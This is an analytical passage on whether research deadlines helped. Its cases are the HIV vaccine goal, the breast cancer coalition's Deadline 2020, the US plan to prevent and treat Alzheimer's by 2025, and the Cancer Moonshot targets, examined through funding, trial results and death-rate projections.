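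Much deeper cuts came in 2025. NIH ended a $258 million programme that was central to the search for a vaccine, according to NDTV Profit's *HIV, TB Vaccine Research In Limbo As Trump Administration Delays Funding Renewals*. The government also cancelled a $45 million foreign aid grant to African scientists who were about to enrol the first volunteers in a vaccine trial. NPR's *The near death -- and last-minute reprieve -- of a trial* (2026) recounts how the trial survived.

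NIH also pays most of the cost of four networks that run HIV trials, including the HIV Vaccine Trials Network, under grants that end on 30 November 2027. NIH had expected to open the renewal process by August 2026 but did not. In October it told researchers to hold off on new studies that would run past the end of the grants. It published the funding notices in November, as Hull (2026) reported in *Ensuring the future of clinical trials networks*.

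The networks may still do less vaccine work than before. According to *New US HIV research plan* (Collins, 2026), NIH's plan for HIV research to 2030 prioritises getting existing tools to patients over basic and clinical science. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has favoured spending on tools such as lenacapavir, a preventive injection needed only twice a year.

These cuts are hard to attribute to the missed 2007 deadline, because the same administration also cut foreign aid and HIV prevention staff, neither of which had missed such a deadline. But two decades of failed trials have probably made vaccine research easier to cut, and good preventive drugs make a vaccine look less urgent.

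### "The end of breast cancer" becomes "know how to end breast cancer"

The National Breast Cancer Coalition represents hundreds of patient groups and other organizations. By 2010 it had helped win billions of dollars for research, including funding for a Defense Department programme, and its leaders had decided that continuing the same approach wouldn't end the disease. On 20 September 2010 the coalition announced its Breast Cancer Deadline 2020 campaign, and Clinton later became the campaign's honorary chair.

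The National Breast Cancer Coalition's *Breast Cancer Deadline 2020 2nd Annual Progress Report* (2012) defined the deadline as "the end of breast cancer by January 1, 2020". The *3rd Annual Progress Report* (2013) changed this to "we will know how to end breast cancer by January 1, 2020". Both definitions appear in the same standard paragraph about what the coalition did in September 2010, so anyone who read only the later report would have thought the weaker goal was the original one.

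The new goal was more realistic but much harder to check. Counting new cases and deaths would show whether breast cancer had ended, but knowing how to end it could mean having either a promising idea or proof that the idea works. Suppose a vaccine prevents half of all breast cancers, and 3 in every 1,000 unvaccinated women of the relevant age develop the disease each year. A trial with 10,000 women in each group would see about 30 cases a year without the vaccine and 15 with it. After smaller trials of safety and dose, researchers would probably want several years of results from this large trial, so they would have needed to start it by about 2015 to have proof by January 2020.

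In November 2012, between the two reports, *Nature* called the deadline a "misguided cancer goal" that might damage public trust in research. The criticism may have prompted the new wording, but the only evidence for that is the timing. The coalition was open about the new goal. NPR's *Breast Cancer Patients Seek More Control Over Research Agenda* (2014) explained that the aim was to work out by 2020 how to end the disease, not to eradicate it by then.

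### What the coalition's reports measured

The reports rejected five-year survival as a measure of progress, for much the same reasons as Bailar, and said there had been no breakthroughs in the previous year. Breast cancer killed 119 American women a day in 1991 and an estimated 108 a day in 2012, and the reports warned that at this pace it could take "a few centuries" to end the disease. If daily deaths kept falling by 11 every 21 years, they would take another 206 years to reach zero.

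This calculation is too pessimistic because the population had grown and aged. The age-adjusted death rate from breast cancer fell by about a third between 1990 and 2010, or roughly 2% a year. At that pace, a 90% cut would take about 110 years. The coalition was still right that existing methods would not come close to ending breast cancer by 2020, but its claim that death rates had "not changed significantly" was wrong.

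The reports' funding figures show no sign of mobilization in the first two years. The National Cancer Institute's spending on breast cancer fell from $631 million in 2010 to $603 million in 2012, and the Defense Department's grants fell from $138 million to $99 million. But the coalition's president, Fran Visco, told NPR that the problem was how scientists spent the money, and more funding was not the coalition's main aim. The share of federal funds going to research on how breast cancer progresses and spreads did rise.

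The coalition also wanted a national commission to look for neglected leads in existing research. Its 2015 bill won 274 sponsors in the House and 54 in the Senate, a majority in each chamber. But House leaders were not bound by an advocacy group's deadline, and they never allowed a vote.

### The Artemis Project and the objection from patients

The clearest result of the deadline was the Artemis Project, which the coalition started in 2011. Advocates chose the questions and recruited scientists from different fields to work on them together. One group worked on a vaccine to prevent breast cancer. Another studied how to stop the disease from spreading, including why stray cancer cells can lie dormant for years before growing again. Kim Lyerly, a surgeon at Duke University who took part, compared the project's coordination to that of the Apollo program but did not promise an answer by 2020.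 Harold Varmus, by then director of the National Cancer Institute, replied that scientists had always worked in teams as well as alone.

The coalition later quoted participants who said the deadline had made them cooperate and take on bolder questions. The participants had chosen to join, and the coalition selected the quotations, so this is weak evidence about scientists in general. It does suggest that a deadline can help a small group of willing people coordinate.

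Some patients thought the project had left them out. Dian Corneliussen-James had metastatic breast cancer, which had spread to other parts of her body, and had co-founded METAvivor, a group for patients with the disease. She wrote about the campaign's priorities for 2016 in *An Open Letter to Fran Visco of National Breast Cancer Coalition*, asking, "Why does Deadline 2020 ignore us?" Breast cancer was still killing close to 41,000 Americans a year, and she argued that nobody could talk of ending it without making it a priority to extend these patients' lives.

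The coalition answered that it supported people with metastatic disease through its other work, including clinical trials and the Defense Department's programme, and had designed Artemis to add to this. That is a reasonable division of labour for one organization. But her objection is stronger against the reworded deadline, because if scientists had found a way to prevent breast cancer by 2020, the coalition could have claimed success while tens of thousands of people a year kept dying of it.

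### The coalition's verdict in 2020

The National Breast Cancer Coalition's *Deadline 2020 White Paper* described the coalition as "remarkably close to reaching our goal". Its main evidence was a breast cancer vaccine that Artemis scientists had developed. They had designed a trial and begun the approval process with the US drug regulator, and they expected to start testing the vaccine in people in late 2020. This would be only a phase 1 trial. AVAC had estimated that HIV vaccines at this stage were at least nine years from success, and that estimate proved too optimistic.

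The coalition did say that nobody could yet call this the beginning of the end of breast cancer, and that its progress was "inadequate" until the disease was gone or harmless. It blamed part of the shortfall on the recession and a lack of national leadership. It also wrote that the deadline "was not a promise" but a call to action. But in 2014 Visco had told NPR that she planned to end her career in breast cancer advocacy if the group missed its goal. This was a commitment device that put her own career at stake, but it depended on someone deciding whether the coalition had missed. The coalition had no outside judge, and the phrase "remarkably close" did not settle whether it had.

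### What yearly reporting did

Reporting helped most with exposing failure early. AVAC could do this nine years before the deadline because it compared the number of vaccines in trials with the time each still needed. The breast cancer coalition's reports covered the state of the disease and the coalition's own activities in detail, but neither subject shows how close scientists are to knowing how to end breast cancer. By 2015, for example, the coalition could have reported that no breast cancer vaccine was ready for a large trial, and readers would have known that the deadline was unlikely to be met.

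It is less clear that the reports kept effort up. Funding for HIV vaccines grew while AVAC was predicting failure, so early honesty at least didn't scare funders away. AVAC wrote in its third countdown report, in 2000, that "neither the rhetoric nor more dollars" had produced a major breakthrough. For breast cancer, the yearly reports may have helped keep volunteers and scientists together for a decade, but federal funding fell at first.

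Yearly reports can also make it easier to redefine a goal, since each edition replaces the last and few readers compare them. AVAC could hardly have changed its goal unnoticed, because the goal came from a president's speech that AVAC quoted on the first page. The breast cancer coalition wrote its own goal and restated it every year. It could have let readers judge the change by printing the 2010 announcement beside the new wording, with a sentence explaining why the goal had changed.

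## Preventing and treating Alzheimer's disease by 2025

In 2012 the US government undertook in its Alzheimer's plan to "prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease by 2025". Spending on dementia research grew greatly in the years that followed. Doctors now have two drugs that slow the disease a little, but nobody has shown how to prevent it. Unlike the National Breast Cancer Coalition, which kept its deadline but weakened its goal, the government kept both until the deadline had passed, and then wrote a new goal without a date.

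### Where the date came from

President Obama signed the National Alzheimer's Project Act in January 2011. It required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write a national plan, update it every year and consult an advisory council of officials, researchers, doctors, patients and carers. The Act set no date for a treatment, but HHS included a 2025 deadline in a draft it showed the council in January 2012 and kept it in the first plan that May. Vradenburg (2012), in *The New National Plan to Address Alzheimer's*, calls this the first such time frame the federal government had adopted for the disease.

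HHS does not seem to have published any calculation behind its choice of 2025. It most likely chose that year because the Act was due to expire then, so the goal covered the whole life of the project. The date also seems to have come before the research plan, because scientists drew up a timeline of milestones from 2012 to 2025 at a meeting in May 2012, four months after HHS had proposed the date.

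The council's members found the draft goals appropriate, though one asked for numerical goals that would show progress over time. According to MPR News' *Mayo Alzheimer's expert lauds new federal initiative* (2012), the council's chairman, the Mayo Clinic neurologist Ronald Petersen, acknowledged that thirteen years might seem short. Later in 2012 the council recommended measurable milestones for the 2025 goal and a yearly report to Congress, including any corrections needed to meet the date.

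### How the date was tied to money

The Act provided no money, and *US wants effective Alzheimer's treatment by 2025* (Neergaard, 2012) noted that the January draft didn't explain how to pay for the research. HHS based the first plan on what its agencies already had.

The link to money came later, through the professional judgment budget, an uncut request like those the National Cancer Institute had been sending since the 1970s. Hodes and Adams (2026), in *Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias Research Update*, describe how NIH prepares it. Each year NIH holds a research summit on Alzheimer's disease, related dementias, or care. It then updates its milestones, which are specific steps toward the national plan's goals, each with criteria for success. From these it estimates how much additional money it needs, and sends the figure to the president and then to Congress. NIH has done this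 since 2016 because Congress requires it.

GAO's *National Alzheimer's Project*, a June 2026 audit, puts NIH's spending on dementia research at $448 million in 2011. Hodes and Adams give the figures from 2015:

| Year | NIH dementia research | Rise on the year before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | $631 million | |
| 2016 | $986 million | 56% |
| 2017 | $1,423 million | 44% |
| 2018 | $1,911 million | 34% |
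| 2019 | $2,398 million | 25% |
| 2020 | $2,869 million | 20% |
| 2021 | $3,251 million | 13% |
| 2022 | $3,514 million | 8% |
| 2023 | $3,761 million | 7% |
| 2024 | $3,859 million | 3% |

Congress clearly gave dementia research priority. Spending on it rose about sixfold between 2015 and 2024, or more than fourfold after inflation, while NIH's whole budget grew by a little over half.

The date alone did not cause this growth. Spending grew by about 9% a year from 2011 to 2015, though the 2025 goal was in place for most of that time, and by about 22% a year over the next nine years. The yearly estimates probably helped, because they showed legislators what the goal required in the next budget. A date makes such estimates easier, since a goal without one doesn't imply any particular pace. But the first estimate and the first big rise came at about the same time, so the same support in Congress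 probably explains both.

Campaigners also had a strong argument that did not depend on the date. Legislators could vote for more research simply in the hope of reducing the cost of care. *The National Alzheimer's Project Act*, a page by the Alzheimer's Impact Movement, the Alzheimer's Association's lobbying arm, states that in 2010 the government spent less than a penny on research for every dollar it spent on care. By GAO's figures, Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, spent about $246 billion on dementia services in 2025. Research spending in 2024 equalled about 1.6 cents for each of those dollars.

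Most of the research money came too late to produce a treatment by 2025. NIH spent about $24 billion on dementia research from 2016 to 2024, 60% of it in the last four years. By early 2026, NIH's drug development programme had helped move 25 new drug candidates into human trials, but 17 were still in phase 1 and only one had reached phase 3.

### Two drugs that slow the disease

The words "effectively treat" don't specify how well a drug has to work. The Act itself sets a stricter standard. According to Lamont, in *National Alzheimer's Project Act Overview*, it calls for treatments that would "prevent, halt, or reverse" the disease. The country met the treatment half of the goal if slowing the disease is enough, but not if a drug has to halt or reverse it.

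The FDA gave full approval to lecanemab in July 2023 and approved donanemab a year later. Both are antibodies for people with early symptoms. Their makers tested them against a placebo for about a year and a half, lecanemab in Clarity AD and donanemab in TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2. Both trials rated memory, thinking and everyday functioning on a scale from 0 to 18, with higher scores meaning worse impairment.

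| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the trial | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Average worsening on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Slowing of decline | 27% | 29% |
| Brain swelling on placebo | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Brain swelling on the drug | 12.6% | 24.0% |

If patients decline at a steady rate, the percentages mean that people on lecanemab got as much worse in 18 months as people on placebo did in about 13, a delay of about five months. The same calculation gives nearly the same delay for donanemab. The trials can't show whether the delay keeps growing with longer treatment.

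Most people with brain swelling had no symptoms, but three people in the donanemab trial died after serious swelling or bleeding. The risk is higher for people with two copies of APOE e4, a gene variant that also makes Alzheimer's disease more likely.

Few patients get either drug. Both are for the early stages of the disease, and patients often wait so long for a specialist that they are no longer eligible. Medicare pays for the drugs only when the patient is in a study that collects data on how they work in practice. That is a reasonable condition for drugs with small benefits and real risks, and Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research defended it before the council in 2026. An at-home injection of lecanemab may make treatment easier.

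It is generous to call a five-month delay effective treatment. WLRN's *RFK Jr., Dr. Oz visit Broward Health to outline new federal Alzheimer's initiative* (2026) quotes Kyle Diamantas, the acting head of the FDA, as saying that "slowing decline after symptoms appear is no longer enough". Still, in 2012 doctors had nothing that slowed the disease. It is hard to say how much the national goal contributed, because drug companies ran the decisive trials and would have had a huge market without it.

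### Prevention

Researchers have made less progress on prevention than on treatment. One of the first trials NIH funded under the plan gave the antibody solanezumab to older people who had amyloid in their brains but no symptoms. Amyloid is a protein that forms plaques between brain cells in Alzheimer's disease. In 2023 the researchers reported that about four and a half years of treatment had not slowed the participants' decline.

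A more hopeful result comes from families with a rare inherited form of the disease, whose symptoms begin at a predictable age. Randall Bateman, who leads the research, told the council in February 2026 that ten years of gantenerumab, another antibody against amyloid, had delayed symptoms and halved the risk of progression (Advisory Council on Alzheimer's Research, Care, and Services' *Summary of Meeting* (2026)). But the group treated longest had only 22 people, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. It may also differ in people who develop the disease in old age, as nearly all patients do.

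The best evidence for ordinary older people concerns lifestyle. In the U.S. POINTER trial, one group followed a structured programme of exercise, diet, mental activity and health checks, while another chose its own changes with less support. Scores on tests of thinking and memory improved in both groups, and somewhat more in the structured one. Alzheimer's Association and Alzheimer's Impact Movement (2026) cite an estimate that the structured programme protected people from up to two years of normal ageing. The trial did not include a group without lifestyle changes, so some of the improvement might have come from practice at the tests. It also did not measure how many people developed dementia.

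For prevention, Hodes and Adams list "no effective strategies known" in 2012, and intensive blood pressure control and combined lifestyle programmes in 2026. This is progress in reducing risk, but it doesn't amount to preventing Alzheimer's disease.

### Did urgency favour amyloid?

Lecanemab and donanemab both remove amyloid. According to the amyloid hypothesis, the build-up of this protein sets off the disease, so removing it should slow or prevent the damage. Critics argue that the field spent too long on this idea at the expense of others. A deadline could have made the problem worse, because most of the drugs closest to success in 2012 targeted amyloid. The trial of solanezumab, another amyloid drug, fits this argument, since HHS listed it among three new NIH trials in the plan's first year and neither of the others tested a rival idea about the cause.

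However, the 2025 deadline can't have started the focus on amyloid. John Hardy and Gerald Higgins published the best-known version of the hypothesis in 1992. Companies tested an amyloid vaccine in people around 2000, and by 2009 two antibodies against amyloid were in phase 3 trials.

Relying on one idea is risky when most drugs fail. Dalmacija Danas' *Alzheimer više nije bolest protiv koje se ne može ništa?*, a Croatian news article on the World Alzheimer Report 2026, puts the failure rate of experimental dementia drugs between 2000 and 2020 at more than 99%. At a 1% success rate, 25 independent candidates would have only about a 22% chance of producing one that works. Extra candidates help much less when they share one idea, as with the HIV vaccines. Even a correct idea about amyloid might not be enough, since most people diagnosed with Alzheimer's have more than one kind of damage in the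 brain.

As the budget grew, NIH's research became more varied. Its drug programme now covers about a dozen kinds of target, including inflammation, blood vessels, metabolism and tau, a protein that forms tangles inside brain cells. But a list of targets doesn't show how the money is divided, since one large amyloid trial can cost more than many small projects. Spending on the related dementias rose from $120 million in 2015 to $931 million in 2024, or from 19% to 24% of the total. The Alzheimer's Association and its lobbying arm still wanted the next plan to continue diversifying research "beyond amyloid".

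On this evidence, the money that followed the 2025 goal probably broadened research more than it narrowed it. The FDA's 2021 approval of an earlier drug, aducanumab, is a clearer sign of haste. The agency approved it based on evidence that it removed amyloid, although the two main trials had conflicting results on whether it helped patients and nearly all of the agency's outside advisers were unconvinced. The manufacturer abandoned the drug in 2024. The council had asked in 2012 for faster access to new treatments, so the 2025 deadline may have added to the pressure to approve it. But patients with a fatal disease and no good treatment would have pressed for approval anyway.

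### What became of "by 2025"

HHS changed the first goal's wording several times, and not always consistently:

| Date | Document | First goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2012 | First national plan | "Prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease by 2025" |
| 2022 | Annual update | Adds "and related dementias", keeps the date |
| December 2024 | Announcement of the 2024 update | "Prevent and treat", with no date |
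| February 2026 | Officials' slides for the council | Original wording, with the date |
| April 2026 | 2025 update | Date in the list of goals, but not in the section heading |
| October 2026 | New national plan | "Accelerating discovery and innovation to prevent and treat" the diseases, with no date reported |

The 2022 wording, posted in ALZConnected's *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease*, is no more ambitious than the original, though it appears to be. HHS had explained in 2012 that its use of "Alzheimer's disease" included the related dementias. The first sign of the date disappearing is in *HHS Releases 2024 Update to the National Plan To Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2024), an announcement by ACL, the HHS agency that supports older and disabled people. Its list was a summary, so the date may have been left out for brevity and not because of a decision to drop it. Lamont and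 Okafor's slides, *Approach for Updating National Plan 2026-2035*, still included the date more than a year later.

In its *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), published in April 2026, HHS acknowledged that 2025 had ended and the disease was "not yet entirely preventable or treatable". It then listed the two drugs, two new blood tests and more than 80 regions of the genome linked to the disease. The word "entirely" overstates the progress on prevention. In the same passage, HHS gave the goal as preventing "or" effectively treating the disease, which an effective drug alone could have met. This was probably a slip, because the correct wording appears a page earlier.

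At the council's February meeting, officials said they wanted "a new goal and approach for 2035", not just a later date. That was sensible, since moving the deadline by ten years without asking why the country had missed it would have repeated the original mistake. But wanting a new approach doesn't explain why the new research goal has no date.

### GAO's audit

GAO found that HHS still had no good way to tell how the project as a whole was doing, fourteen years after the council had asked for measurable milestones. The plan had long-term goals but lacked near-term goals that each had a measure, a target number and a time frame. HHS used to publish an appendix with targets and dates for some activities, but stopped with the 2020 plan because the work was onerous and few people seemed interested. GAO reviewed the last version of the appendix and found that most of it didn't meet GAO's standard.

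HHS replied that its agencies set their own near-term goals, so goals for the whole project would duplicate them. It also had no dedicated money for coordination. NIH did show GAO goals with numbers and dates, and its research milestones were more detailed than anything the National Cancer Institute had for 2015. But an agency can complete many research steps without bringing the country much closer to preventing the disease. GAO objected that separate agency goals did not guarantee progress toward the shared ones.

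The council had made 285 recommendations by 2024. HHS recorded 72 as fully carried out and 143 as partly carried out, but did not tell the council which ones. The council barely functioned in 2025, the deadline year, and issued no recommendations. HHS suspended the council's public meetings after January and dismissed 11 of its 12 members from outside government in August, so most of the people best placed to hold the government to the deadline were gone when it arrived. HHS swore in replacements the following February.

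GAO made four recommendations, one of which was to set near-term goals for each long-term goal. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. GAO listed the first goal without "by 2025" and did not mention that the date had passed.

### An extension to 2035 without a new promise

In October 2024, before the deadline, Congress extended the Act to 2035. A companion law requires NIH to keep sending its professional judgment budget until then. Congress evidently still supported the project despite the approaching miss, although growth in research spending had already slowed to 3%.

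Some signs of impatience appeared after the 2025 deadline. At the February 2026 meeting, Jonathan Weiss, a new member of the council, asked why such large investments had done so little for patients. The White House's 2027 budget request would cut NIH by $5 billion, to $41 billion, according to National Law Review's *Aging, Reimagined* (2026). That cut would affect research into every disease, so it is poor evidence that NIH is being penalized for missing the Alzheimer's goal. Congress had rejected deep cuts for 2026.

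HHS (2026) announced the new plan on 22 October. It has four goals instead of six, and reducing the risk of dementia comes first. Walters (2026), in *HHS Updates National Alzheimer Disease Plan to Prioritize Prevention*, reports that HHS will measure progress toward each goal and publish the results in 2027, but gave no timetable for most of the new work. The plan is meant to guide the government through 2035, which is the end of the programme rather than a target date for a treatment.

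One federal project has its own schedule. Researchers will test five to ten treatments in people whose blood shows early signs of Alzheimer's disease, dropping the weaker ones along the way. UA.News' *US launches trial platform for Alzheimer's prevention* reports up to $41 million in funding over four years. The researchers expect to finish with safety data, blood test measurements and a list of candidates for larger trials. That is a reasonable plan for four years, because tests of even disappointing treatments will produce the data.

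The missing date makes the professional judgment budget harder to prepare. NIH must still estimate every year how much money it needs to reach the plan's goals, and that amount depends heavily on how soon it is supposed to reach them.

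## The Cancer Moonshot targets of 2016 and 2022

The government's new Alzheimer's plan sets no date for its research goal. The Cancer Moonshot had a deadline when it began in 2016 under Vice President Joe Biden, whom President Obama put in charge, but its goal of making a decade's worth of progress against cancer in five years was vague. In 2022 Biden, by then president, relaunched the Moonshot with a goal that anyone could check, to cut the age-adjusted death rate from cancer by at least half in 25 years, which makes the deadline 2047.

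### A decade's worth of progress in five years

The 2016 goal came without a measure of progress or an estimate of how much progress an ordinary decade brings, and people would have needed both to judge it. Leaving them out was at least partly a choice.

At a joint meeting of two National Cancer Institute (NCI) advisory boards on 21 June 2016, Lincoln Stein, who directed a computational biology programme in Ontario, asked whether anyone had discussed an endpoint for the Moonshot, like planting a flag on the Moon or reading the last letter of the human genome. "Not a single achievable endpoint, no," replied Doug Lowy, the NCI's acting director. He thought a single target might imply that the work was finished once they reached it. Tyler Jacks, who chaired one of the boards, said Biden himself contrasted the Moonshot with Apollo in this way, because cancer is at least 200 diseases. The Cancer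 Letter's *The Moonshot’s Metric for Success*, which reports the exchange, calls the goal "perhaps deliberately vague".

Lowy's argument against a single endpoint is good, but it doesn't rule out several. The Human Genome Project had separate targets for its maps, costs and accuracy, and nobody expected the project to be complete once the maps were done.

The boards also discussed how to show results to Congress, which would have to keep voting for the money. M.K. Holohan Quattrocchi, the NCI's head of congressional relations, said that legislators responded well to tangible examples such as blood tests and early detection. Such examples make sense in a briefing, but they can't be used to judge the goal, because any five years of cancer research will produce some good ones.

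The cancer death rate is one possible test of the goal to make a decade's worth of progress in five years. The rate fell by 1.4% a year from 2000 to 2015, which amounts to about 13% over a decade. To match that in five years, it would have to fall by 2.8% a year. It fell by 2.3% a year from 2016 to 2019, and five years at that pace would cut it by 11%, or about eight years' worth of progress at the earlier rate.

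By this test the country fell somewhat short. But research that began in 2017 could hardly have saved many lives by 2019, so the Moonshot deserves little credit for the faster decline or blame for the shortfall. Counting new drugs or discoveries would give a different answer, and the goal didn't specify which measure to use.

### What the $1.8 billion paid for

In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which authorized $1.8 billion for the Moonshot over seven years, an average of about $257 million a year. The funding ran until 2023, two years after the deadline for the five-year goal.

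The Blue Ribbon Panel, an expert group, considered nearly 1,600 comments and ideas and made ten recommendations. Slides by Rathmell (2024), then the NCI's director, list most of them. The panel wanted a national system for sharing cancer data, a three-dimensional atlas of tumours, more research on what drives childhood cancers, and wider use of proven prevention and screening. It also wanted to reduce the side effects of treatment, use past patients' data to predict how others will fare, and develop new technologies. Its other recommendations concerned immunotherapy (treatment that helps the immune system attack cancer), resistance to treatment, and involving patients directly in research. These are reasonable directions, but most have no natural finishing point.

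In 2021, Sharpless and Singer's *The Cancer Moonshot* gave the NCI's own account of the results. It reported that the NCI had spent nearly $1 billion on more than 240 research projects, and that more than 50 cancer centres had added programmes to help patients stop smoking. In 2020, 70,000 people had used the Moonshot's shared data systems for nearly 70 million hours of analysis. Moonshot-funded researchers had to publish in journals that anyone could read for free, and the NCI had persuaded some leading journals to allow this for the first time.

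Norman Sharpless was the NCI's director and Dinah Singer led its Moonshot work, so they were assessing their own programme. Most of their figures measure activity, as Rauscher's did in 1975. The change in publishing is more convincing, because the NCI made it a condition of funding and outsiders could see whether researchers complied. An independent evaluator would want to know how many of the 240 projects the NCI would have funded anyway, and whether the new networks produced results that separate laboratories would have missed.

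Some evidence of better coordination comes from the June 2016 meeting. James Doroshow, who ran the NCI's treatment division, said that researchers who wanted to test two companies' drugs together could spend a year or more negotiating, and sometimes never got permission. The NCI proposed to act as a broker and keep a common list of drugs for researchers to use. Doroshow hoped to have the companies' replies before a Moonshot summit at the end of that month. The idea predated the Moonshot, as the NCI had already spent most of two years securing 24 drugs for one large trial, but the summit gave the companies a reason to answer quickly.

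The near deadline may also have influenced which research got money. Sharpless and Singer wrote that the Moonshot focused on areas "most likely to undergo rapid translation to the patient". This looks like a mild distortion, though the tumour atlas and the work on childhood cancers were not quick projects. Lowy had told the advisory boards that the NCI would continue to support important research outside the Moonshot.

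The 2021 account doesn't mention the goal of making a decade's worth of progress in five years, although the five years were nearly over. It describes the Moonshot as halfway through its funding and lists its goals as faster discovery, more collaboration and better data sharing. Some people have since forgotten the original goal. *Shooting for the Moon*, a paper about whether Canada could halve its cancer death rate, wrongly states that Biden announced the 50% target in 2016.

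### Half the death rate by 2047

On 2 February 2022, Biden promised to cut "today's age-adjusted death rate from cancer" by at least half within 25 years. He also promised to improve the experience of people living with cancer and their families, but set no measure for this goal. The White House's plans, described in *Biden-Harris Administration Sets Goal of Reducing Cancer Death Rate*, included a White House coordinator, a "Cancer Cabinet" of federal agencies, and a campaign to make up more than 9.5 million cancer screenings that Americans had missed during the pandemic. The announcement did not specify a new sum for research.

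Sharpless explained the target to an NCI advisory board eight days later. The latest rate, from data through 2019, was 146 deaths per 100,000 people, so the country would have to reach 73. He preferred death rates to other measures because earlier diagnosis does not distort them, as Bailar had argued in 1986. He called the goal bold but "very achievable", because the rate had been falling since the 1990s and the country could "continue that trend and even accelerate it".

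The NCI's finances did not match the ambition. Congress had not passed a budget for the year, and the institute was temporarily funding applications from established researchers only if reviewers ranked them in the top 9%. The $1.8 billion was also due to run out at the end of the 2023 fiscal year. According to The Cancer Letter's *NCI starts to unpack Biden's Moonshot 2.0 goal*, political and scientific leaders in the field expected new money to follow Biden's announcement.

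The White House also wanted the NCI to move quickly on blood tests that screen for many cancers at once, which companies and researchers usually called "multi-cancer early detection" tests. Lowy persuaded the institute to drop the word "early" because nobody had proved that the tests found cancer early. Sharpless warned that the tests might lead doctors to treat harmless growths, as had happened in the breast screening project of the 1970s. The new goal doesn't seem to have made the NCI less careful in this case.

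### The projection of 44%

A team at the NCI then worked out whether the country was on course. Shiels, Lipkowitz and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities for Achieving the Cancer Moonshot Goal*, used death certificates from 2000 to 2019 to estimate how fast death rates were changing, both for all cancers together and for the six types that cause 57% of cancer deaths. The National Cancer Institute's *NCI study outlines opportunities to achieve President Biden’s Cancer Moonshot goal* gives the most recent trends:

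| Cancer | Period | Yearly change in death rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lung | 2014–2019 | −4.7% |
| Colorectal | 2010–2019 | −2.0% |
| Breast | 2013–2019 | −1.2% |
| Prostate | 2013–2019 | −0.6% |
| Liver | 2016–2019 | −0.5% |
| Pancreatic | 2006–2019 | +0.2% |
| All other types | 2016–2019 | −1.7% |
| All cancers | 2016–2019 | −2.3% |

If the overall cancer death rate kept falling by 2.3% a year from 2022 to 2047, it would end at 0.977^25, or about 56%, of its starting value, a cut of 44%. Halving it by 2047 would take a fall of 2.7% a year. At 2.3% a year, the rate would drop from 146 deaths per 100,000 to about 82 in 2047 instead of 73, and would reach 73 about five years late.

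The assumption is simple and easy to check, but it extrapolates from four years of data to 25, and the rate fell unusually fast in those four years. If the rate fell by 1.4% a year, as it did from 2000 to 2015, the cut over 25 years would be only 30%.

Even the recent pace of decline was uncertain. *Annual Report to the Nation on the Status of Cancer, Part 1* estimates that death rates among men fell by 2.3% a year from 2015 to 2018, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 3.1%. Over 25 years, the low end would cut the rate by 33% and the high end by 54%, so nobody could tell from the data available in 2022 whether the country was already on course to meet the target.

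Meredith Shiels and colleagues saw wider use of existing methods as the best opportunity to speed the decline. This would include helping more people avoid or quit smoking, using colonoscopy more to prevent and detect colorectal cancer, and using hormone therapy more to prevent and treat breast cancer. Doctors could also find and treat more hepatitis B and C infections, which cause liver cancer. Prostate, liver and pancreatic cancer would also require new approaches. Shiels said only that the goal "might be achievable" if more people had access to the existing tools.

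*Estimated US Cancer Deaths Prevented* used a model to test part of this and found that raising the use of recommended screening by ten percentage points could prevent thousands of deaths from lung, colorectal, breast and cervical cancer. But the model counts deaths over people's whole lives, so some of the benefit would come after 2047.

The 2022 target is much like the NCI's 1985 plan to halve the cancer death rate by 2000. But in 1985 the rate was still rising, so the entire reduction had to come from changes in smoking, diet, screening and treatment. By 2022 the rate was falling, and the recent trend, if it continued, would cut it by 44%, against a target of 50%.

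### Cancer deaths since 2019

So far the trend has not lasted. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cancer death rate fell 1.7%, from 141.8 per 100,000 in 2023 to 139.4 in 2024. Measured from the 146 that Sharpless used for 2019, the rate has fallen by an average of only 0.9% a year.

To reach 73 by 2047, it now has to fall by 2.8% a year. The table shows where other rates of decline would lead.

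| Yearly fall from 2024 | Deaths per 100,000 in 2047 | Cut from 146 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9% (average since 2019) | 113 | 23% |
| 1.7% (2023 to 2024) | 94 | 36% |
| 2.3% (2016 to 2019) | 82 | 44% |
| 2.8% (needed) | 73 | 50% |

The slower decline may be temporary. The pandemic disrupted screening and care, and statisticians have changed the population estimates used to calculate the rates. Lung cancer mortality is still falling fast. *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers* reports a decline of 4.4% a year among men from 2012 to 2024. But the decline in colorectal cancer mortality among men slowed to 1.2% a year, from 2.7% between 1999 and 2011.

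The number of cancer deaths is still rising because the population is growing and ageing. It rose from 613,352 in 2023 to 619,876 in 2024. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives a provisional figure of 622,832 for 2025 but no age-adjusted cancer rate, and *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) projects 626,140 deaths for 2026. Anyone who mistakenly took Biden to have promised half as many deaths would conclude that the country was moving away from the target. Even the screening study describes the goal as halving the *number* of cancer deaths.

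### The Moonshot and the NCI since January 2025

The 2022 goal depended on later presidents pursuing it, and the next one took office within three years. By March 2025 the NCI was flagging "Cancer Moonshot" as a "controversial" term in its guidance, according to STAT's *Trump budget cuts blindside cancer researchers and patients* (2025). CBS News reported that the government had cut off millions of dollars for cancer research at a Harvard centre started in 2020 as part of the Moonshot.

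Pradhan and Allen (2025), in *World's Premier Cancer Institute Faces Crippling Cuts and Chaos*, describe an exodus from the NCI of clinicians, scientists and other staff, some of whom the government had fired. Layoffs that April also hit federal tobacco control hard, as AACR's *Cancer Policy Monitor* (2025) noted. The tobacco control layoffs may matter more for the 2047 goal than the fate of the Moonshot's name, since reducing smoking is one of the surest ways to lower the death rate.

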